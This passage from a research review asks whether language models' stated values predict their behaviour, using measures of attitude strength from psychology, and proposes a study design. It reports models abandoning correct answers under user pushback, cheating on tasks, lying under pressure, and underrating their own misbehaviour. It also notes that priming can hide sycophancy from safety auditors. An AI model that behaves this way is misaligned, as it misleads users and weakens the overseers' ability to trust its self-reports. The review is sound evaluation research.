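Without a questionnaire in the conversation, models switched to the user's answer in about 55 per cent of dilemmas. They almost never switched after rating statements about independent judgment, but did so 43 per cent of the time after rating statements about deferring. In Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the rate rose from near zero to at least 75 per cent.

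Even the Big Five questionnaire, which does not mention deferring to users, cut the rate to 17 per cent. It also raised the average number of cards models turned over from 8.9 to 13.2. Yet Big Five scores were unrelated to behaviour in both set-ups, so a questionnaire can change behaviour that it does not mention and its scores do not predict. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering makes certain traits salient in the context. They did not try a questionnaire on a neutral subject such as the weather, which would show whether the content matters.

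A safety auditor who asks a model about sycophancy and then tests it in the same conversation could therefore find a near-zero rate of sycophancy in a model that usually gives way to its users. A company could also use this effect to improve the model's behavior by putting the statement about independent judgment into every conversation, but the improvement would not be evidence that the model already held the value.

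To make the models' statements steadier, the researchers gave each model 30 short character descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians, and repeated the experiment. The consistency of stated intentions rose from .53 to .67, and that of attitudes from .62 to .76. However, the statements did not become correspondingly better at predicting actions across conversations. The correlation for sycophancy moved from −.07 to .09, still indistinguishable from zero, and the one for honesty fell from .53 to .38. None of the nine models that had lost the link between statement and action regained it.

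### What the design left constant

A defender of attitude strength can reply that this study never compared strong values with weak ones. It varied temperature, seeds and system prompts, and the prompts were blank or nearly blank ("You are a helpful assistant."). These settings disturb a model's answers without changing what it values. As with the questionnaires in *The Personality Illusion*, a value that never varies adds little to a correlation across settings. Much of the remaining variation comes from the two policies and random sampling.

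The persona results only partly answer this objection. They show that steadier self-reports need not predict behaviour better, but the personas had little to do with the behaviour being predicted. Knowing that a character once threw the discus doesn't help predict whether he would defer to someone about a moral dilemma. Such a description can make a model's answers more consistent without giving it a reason to act differently.

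In the table, honesty had the steadiest self-reports and the strongest positive link between self-reports and behaviour across conversations, as the strength hypothesis predicts. But self-reports on sycophancy were much steadier than those on risk-taking and didn't predict behaviour any better. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

### Agents told to hold a firm view

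Some social scientists hope to use language models in place of human participants. They give each copy of a model a description of a person, then have the copies answer surveys or talk to one another. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents behave in conversation as their survey answers imply. The study did vary firmness, though only by instruction.

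The researchers created 4,800 agents for each of nine topics, from taxes to Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Every agent had a region, age, gender, type of neighbourhood and level of education, and most also had an instruction that gave them a mild or strong view. Each agent, on its own, rated a statement about the topic from 1 to 5 and answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others sway it. The researchers then paired agents for a short discussion, and another model, Qwen3-32B, scored how much each pair agreed from 1 to 5.

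The survey answers carried over in a general way. In Gemma 3 12B, average agreement was 3.76 for agents with identical ratings and 1.90 for those at opposite ends of the scale. Five of nine small open models passed this test. Statement and action shared a source here, the persona in the system prompt, which was present both times. The result shows that a model can apply a description consistently, but not that it has a value of its own.

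The models mostly failed the finer tests. Firm views should bring like-minded people together and push opponents further apart. Pairs in which both agents had the strongest instruction (for example, to like Pepsi and abhor Coca-Cola) agreed more than all other pairs when their ratings were identical, by 0.48 points, but also when their ratings were opposite, by 0.20 points. Only Llama 3.1 8B showed the expected pattern in both cases. Among pairs with opposite ratings, the agents that described themselves as hardest to sway agreed the most, though they should have agreed the least.

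Some of these failures may come from the measurements. Mooney and colleagues report that two agents who both rejected a statement received much lower agreement scores than two who both supported it (2.6 against 4.8). In one of their printed examples, two agents both prefer autumn to spring and say so repeatedly, yet the judge scores their agreement at 2 in every round. In another, two opponents of immigration make the same complaints about it and end with a score of 1. The judge may have scored disagreement with the statement as disagreement with the other agent. The openness score is also flawed, because it counts "yes" answers, and for two of the nine questions a "yes" means that the agent stands its ground.

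The confusion should matter less for opponents, because one defends the statement and the other attacks it. The result for firm instructions is therefore more credible than the result for shared dislikes. One explanation is that models tend to go along with whoever they are talking to, so the partner's words influence the agent more than its own profile does. In one printed conversation, an agent that had given its preference for beaches over mountains the top rating soon told a partner who loves mountains that it prefers mountains. Its answers had also put it at the top of the openness scale, so in this case the change of mind fit its profile.

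### A source that all models share

Even if a model's statements matched its actions across separate conversations, that would not show that the statements describe its own values. Models learn from much the same text, including a great deal about how AI assistants behave. A model could describe a typical assistant and behave roughly like one, and its description would look like self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked for this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine models, three of which they also ran with step-by-step reasoning.

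They used nine tests for behaviours such as sycophancy, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure, and measured how often each model misbehaved in different conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition was an exam subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then predicted these rates in several ways and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

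| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | .16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing its own record in other conditions | .19 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | .28 |
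| Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact questions | .35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | .53 |

The principle of matched specificity predicts a rise like the one from .04 to .24, and here no earlier statement was in view to prime the behaviour. But models did just as well when they answered the same specific questions about AI agents in general. The detail seems to have helped them work out what an assistant would do in that situation, and self-knowledge added almost nothing. Each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour (.27) hardly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (.25).

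Asking models about themselves made one clear difference. From a description alone, they estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general on tests where a high rate is harmful.

The self-reports were also steady when the researchers repeated the questions. When asked how often it would cave in to a user, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0 per cent for every subject. That answer is perfectly stable, but it doesn't help predict the subjects on which the model is likely to give way.

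In some tests, there was little for a model to know about itself because all the models found the same conditions hard. On a test of ability, only about 4 per cent of the measurable variation was specific to a model. Most of the variation was model-specific on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, but self-reports were weak there too. The models saw only the start of a long task in those tests, however. After removing what other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions based on the exact questions still correlated weakly with behaviour (.12), mainly because of the tests of sycophancy and discrimination. Newer systems, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones.

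Other research is more encouraging about self-knowledge. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models could, though only on simple tasks. It also cites Tagliabue and Dung (2025), who found that models' stated preferences between topics often predicted their costly choices in virtual environments. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models improved at the kind of prediction they had practised. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their improved self-reports partly described their behaviour before training.

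A shared picture of AI assistants would also change how to interpret a firm answer. If a model is equally firm in saying that it protects customers' data and that assistants in general do, its firmness may show only how settled that picture is.

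## Whether the measures agree, and what test would decide

A company that wants to know which of a model's values are firm has to choose a measure of firmness. The choice would hardly matter if answer stability, resistance and the other strength measures ranked the values in the same order.

In people, the accessibility and stability of attitudes are barely correlated. No study appears to have applied all the proposed measures to one language model's values, but researchers have compared several pairs of measures.

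### What the paired comparisons found

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compares models' ratings of themselves with a probe's readings of their activations. It covers four mood-like states, such as interest and impulsivity, in eight open models over 100 ten-turn conversations. After each reply, the model rated the state from 0 to 9. The ratings hardly followed the probe's reading of the reply, but they did follow a second reading more closely, taken as the model began to answer the rating question.

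Asking the question changed the state it was meant to measure. It moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same point after the user's real next message, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. Researchers comparing strength measures therefore need to take each one in its own copy of the conversation, which is easy with a model but impossible with a person.

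| Measures compared | Study | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated certainty and token probability | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Facts and language tasks | Weak link (r = .135) |
| Token probabilities and repeated answers | Contreras | Models' own habits | Nearly identical scores (r = .999) in seven models |
| Self-rated certainty and resistance | Huang, Kwak and An | Knowledge, medicine, hateful remarks | Answers that held began with higher ratings in two models and lower ones in a third |
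| Hedging in the first answer and resistance | Nikeghbal and colleagues | Exam questions | Answers that later changed contained more hedging |
| Change in answer entropy and resistance | Qi and Lerman | Health claims | Weak link in one model (r = .19) |
| Stability over repeated runs and resistance | Kaur | Political propositions | Steady answers still moved with the argument |
| Stability over repeated runs and across personas | Costa and colleagues | Moral questionnaire | No link across 15 models (r = −.03) |
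| Probability of a belief and its fit with other beliefs | Dies and colleagues | Facts | Probability explained 39 to 47 per cent of the variation in fit |
| Fit with other beliefs and resistance | Dies and colleagues | Facts | Beliefs that fitted less well usually moved more, by a small amount |
| Probe reading and resistance | Sturgeon and colleagues | Claims made in character | Weak link (r = .21) |
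| Probe reading and self-rating | Martorell and Bianchi | Mood-like states | Weak link before the question, stronger after it |

The only two measures that agree almost perfectly are calculated from the same probabilities. Most of the other relationships are weak, and one changes direction between models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, answers that survived every round of persuasion started with an average confidence of 2.85, while those that gave way started between 3.59 and 4.01.

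Only the work of Kaur and of Costa and colleagues concerns politics or morality. The table omits persistence and unprompted mention because researchers seem not to have compared either with another strength measure.

Some of the disagreement comes from poor measurement. According to *Beyond Social Pressure*, different paraphrases of the same challenge gave only moderately consistent results on whether a model held its position. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) revisits an earlier finding by the same researchers, a large difference between emotional and plain pushback in a small Llama model (odds ratio 4.0). The difference disappeared when they averaged over five paraphrases of each kind, because it had come from the particular sentence they first used.

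### A template from research on people

The study to copy is *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (Conner, Wilding and Norman, 2022), which used several measures of attitude strength at once on the same people. It surveyed 477 British adults three times, a month apart, from December 2020, about six precautions against COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering and keeping a distance. Because everyone answered about all six, the researchers could compare attitudes within a person, much as a study of models would compare values within one model.

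They measured eight attributes. Five were ratings of certainty, importance, knowledge, moral basis and how much thought the person had given the matter. The other three measured conflict: how torn people felt, whether their thoughts and feelings were opposed, and how far apart their thoughts and feelings were. The correlations among the eight ranged from almost zero to .77, with the highest between importance and moral basis.

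Six of the eight measures, when tested one at a time, changed how well people's attitudes predicted what they reported doing a month later. Only importance and the distance between thoughts and feelings still did when the measures were tested together, and only importance did once the researchers also controlled for the stability of the attitude. A study of models that tests only answer entropy, or only resistance, could similarly attribute to one measure an effect that comes from another.

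The result for importance is hard to interpret because people who favoured a precaution also called it important, and the two ratings correlated at .78. Attitude strength is supposed to be independent of whether a person is for or against something, so importance should do little to predict behaviour by itself. Yet each extra point of importance more than doubled the odds that a person complied fully, while at average importance the attitude had no clear effect. Conner and colleagues concede that they may have measured how important the issue was to people, rather than how important their attitude was. They also left out accessibility because they doubted that online response times would be reliable.

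The timing of the measurements matters too. If a study has only two surveys and calculates stability from the change between them, the first attitude score is both the predictor of behaviour and half of the stability measure, and the other half is recorded at the same time as the behaviour (Conner, van Harreveld and Norman, 2022, *Attitude stability as a moderator*). Four surveys solve this, with the first two measuring stability, the third attitude and the fourth behaviour. In three studies of health behaviour, stable attitudes were better predictors, but the advantage shrank in the designs with more surveys.

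When testing a model, researchers can replace separate surveys with separate sets of questions. They would measure attitude strength with one set of wordings and the stated value with another, then observe what the model does.

### Extreme answers and ceilings

Extreme answers tend to be stable because an answer at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. With two options, answer entropy depends only on how far the probability of "yes" is from .5, so it adds no information beyond how extreme the answer is. For example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of .95 has an answer entropy of .20 nats, and so does a model that gives it .05.

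This can produce a false result in the equation for stated and enacted values. Suppose a model acts on a value only when its stated score is far from neutral, so that

enacted = stated × |stated|

where |stated| is the size of the score without its sign. A stated score of .2 gives an enacted score of .04, and one of .9 gives .81. If the strength measure is really just |stated|, the interaction term b3 will equal 1, although strength has contributed nothing of its own. Adding this curve to the equation deals with the problem:

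enacted = b0 + b1·stated + b2·strength + b3·(stated × strength) + b4·(stated × |stated|)

Now b4 measures the effect of extreme answers, and b3 measures only what strength adds to it. Another solution is to match cases, as Dies and colleagues did by comparing beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability.

A ceiling has the opposite effect and can hide a real link. In the COVID-19 study, 47.5 per cent of the behaviour scores were at the maximum, so the researchers could only distinguish full compliance from anything less. Models endorse values such as honesty almost without exception, which leaves little variation to predict from. If the true correlation is .6 and the stated scores for firm values have half the usual standard deviation, the correlation among those values falls to about .35, and firm values would seem to be worse guides to action. Slopes are safer than correlations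 because a narrower range of stated scores does not by itself change the slope. But if nearly every score is the same, neither statistic will help, and researchers need harder situations or less popular values.

### Noise that looks like strength

Random error in either measurement lowers a correlation. If the errors are independent,

observed = true × √(reliability of statement × reliability of action)

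Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences rather than error. Suppose the true correlation between statement and action is .6 for every value a model has. Where the model's answers are steady, the reliabilities might be .9 for both statements and actions, which gives an observed correlation of .54. Where its answers are unsteady, the reliabilities might be .5 for statements and .9 for actions, which gives an observed correlation of .40. Statements would then predict action less well for the unsteady values, even though attitude strength has no effect on the true correlation.

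A larger study would have the same error, but the mistaken result would look more convincing. With nearly 500 independent cases in each group, the difference between .54 and .40 would be statistically significant in a standard test about four times in five.

The same limit applies to the correlations among the strength measures. If entropy and resistance each had a reliability of .5, they would correlate at only .5 even if they measured the same thing. Most of the correlations in the table are well below that, so noise probably doesn't fully explain why they are low.

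Researchers can correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Contreras did this, and the correlations for four of his five traits stayed near zero. But the correction requires knowing the reliabilities, and *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from very short questionnaires are often too low, which makes the corrected correlation too high. In the example, an observed correlation of .40 becomes .60 with the right reliability for the unsteady statements, .5. With a mistaken estimate of .3, it becomes .77, and the unsteady values would seem to predict action better than the steady ones.

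Making a measure more reliable is better than correcting for its unreliability. If one answer has a reliability of .5, the average of nine answers to equally good wordings has a reliability of .9, provided the errors are independent. Often they are not. For example, if a model prefers whichever option comes first, averaging over paraphrases doesn't remove that preference, so researchers also have to vary the order of the options.

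Measures of action usually need the most attention. Huang and colleagues gave ten models the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and each model's English and Chinese scores correlated at .954 or more. The human ratings of behaviour in Contreras's study were much less reliable. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that noise can't be estimated from one run per case, and it uses three. It also shows that when judges disagree about which systems are better, only more judges help, not more test questions. Scoring an agent by the files it changed avoids much of this problem.

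A defender of attitude strength can object that the correction treats each value as a fixed quantity that the questions measure badly, when a weak value may really vary from one occasion to the next. In that case the instability is the weakness itself, and correcting for it removes part of what the researcher wanted to find. Averaging the answers across the nine wordings can test this. If unsteady values then predict action as well as steady ones, the problem was only in the questions. If they still predict worse, the instability probably extends to what the model does.

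### The closest studies so far

Chetvergov and colleagues come closest to the study that is needed. Their models rated actions, chose between them and answered freely in the same 5,144 situations, so differences between the results can't come from differences in topic. For 17 configurations, they could compare the ranking of ten values across the three tasks. The median rank correlation was .73 between ratings and choices, .50 between choices and free answers, and .43 between ratings and free answers. The ratings were therefore a weaker guide to free answers, the task most like ordinary use, than to choices.

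All three figures are exploratory, because the software that inferred values from the actions and answers found too few values to meet the researchers' own standard. When the models later chose between their earlier free answer and one of the prepared actions, all 17 configurations that met the reporting criteria favoured the free answer. A study that shows a model its earlier statement may therefore measure the model's preference for its own text.

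The study has no agent tasks, and with only one answer per question it has no estimate of noise either.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) suggests a baseline that any strength measure should have to beat. It inferred models' preferences from choices with uncertain outcomes and found that the inferred preferences described later actions much better than stated preferences did. If a few earlier choices predict a model's conduct, a company has little reason to ask about its values, however firmly the model states them. Psychologists studying attitude stability made a similar check by controlling for past behaviour, which reduced but did not eliminate the advantage of stable attitudes.

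### A study that could decide

The first test needs only one model, but its parameters have to be open, because persistence and value directions require access to them. Sixteen broad values are too few. The researchers could start from about 100 specific commitments, such as leaving opted-out customers off a mailing list or reporting one's own mistakes, and include some that the model rejects or is neutral about. The study would then have five steps:

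1. Take every strength measure for every commitment, each in its own copy of a conversation. Use several wordings, both option orders and arguments on both sides. Take the reading along the value direction before the model writes anything, and fine-tune separate copies of the model to measure persistence.
2. Measure the stated value with at least nine new wordings.
3. Give the original model agent tasks in fresh conversations that contain no questionnaire. Use 30 situations per commitment and run each three times. The request should not name the value, and acting on it should cost something, such as a missed target.
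4. Add two comparisons. One repeats the strength measures for arbitrary choices, such as fonts. The other repeats the tasks with an explicit instruction to honour the commitment.
5. Fit the equation with the curve for extreme answers, correct for noise, and test the result on tasks kept back from the fitting. Publish the plan beforehand.

Separate conversations are necessary because Kocielnik and colleagues found a link for sycophancy in a shared conversation, but the link disappeared when the conversations were separate. The explicit instruction shows whether the tasks can register any difference. Zhou and Ackerman's plain instruction to make an effort was a check of this kind.

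The design produces 3,000 cases and 9,000 runs. That is manageable, since Chetvergov and colleagues sent nearly 28,000 requests to each configuration, although an agent task costs far more than a multiple-choice question. If the firmer and shakier commitments each supplied 1,500 independent cases, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correlation from .52 to .59, which is the size of the gain found in people. Cases that share a commitment are not independent, so the real chance is lower, and extra money would be better spent on adding commitments than on adding situations.

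| Result after the corrections | View it favours |
|---|---|
| b3 is above zero in agent tasks for most measures, and the measures agree | Strength is a single property, and it makes stated values better guides to action |
| b3 is above zero for one or two measures only | Strength is a family of separate properties, and only some of them matter for action |
| b3 is above zero before the corrections and near zero after them | Noise or extreme answers explain the apparent effect of strength |
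| b3 is above zero for choices in stories and near zero in agent tasks | The measures predict answers, not conduct |
| b1 is above zero and b3 is near zero | Stated values guide action, but firm ones no more than others |
| b3 is below zero | Training in self-description has made the firmest statements the least informative |

A result near zero counts against strength only if the margin of error is small enough to rule out a gain of the size found in people. A positive result needs two further checks. The first is whether the model is firmer about privacy than about fonts. If it is equally firm about both, the measure reflects a general habit of consistency. The second is whether the model's own strength scores predict its actions better than another model's scores do. They may not, because Dies and colleagues found that different models tended to agree on which claims were unusually stable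 for their probability. Some of what a strength measure detects may therefore come from the question rather than the model.

Even then, the study would show only that strength and action are correlated. Conner and colleagues note the same limit in their work and call for experiments that change the strength of an attitude directly. With a model, researchers could train one copy to defend its position on privacy against counterarguments and leave another unchanged, then check that both still give privacy the same stated score. If the trained copy also protected more customers' data in the agent tasks, the added resistance would be the likely cause.
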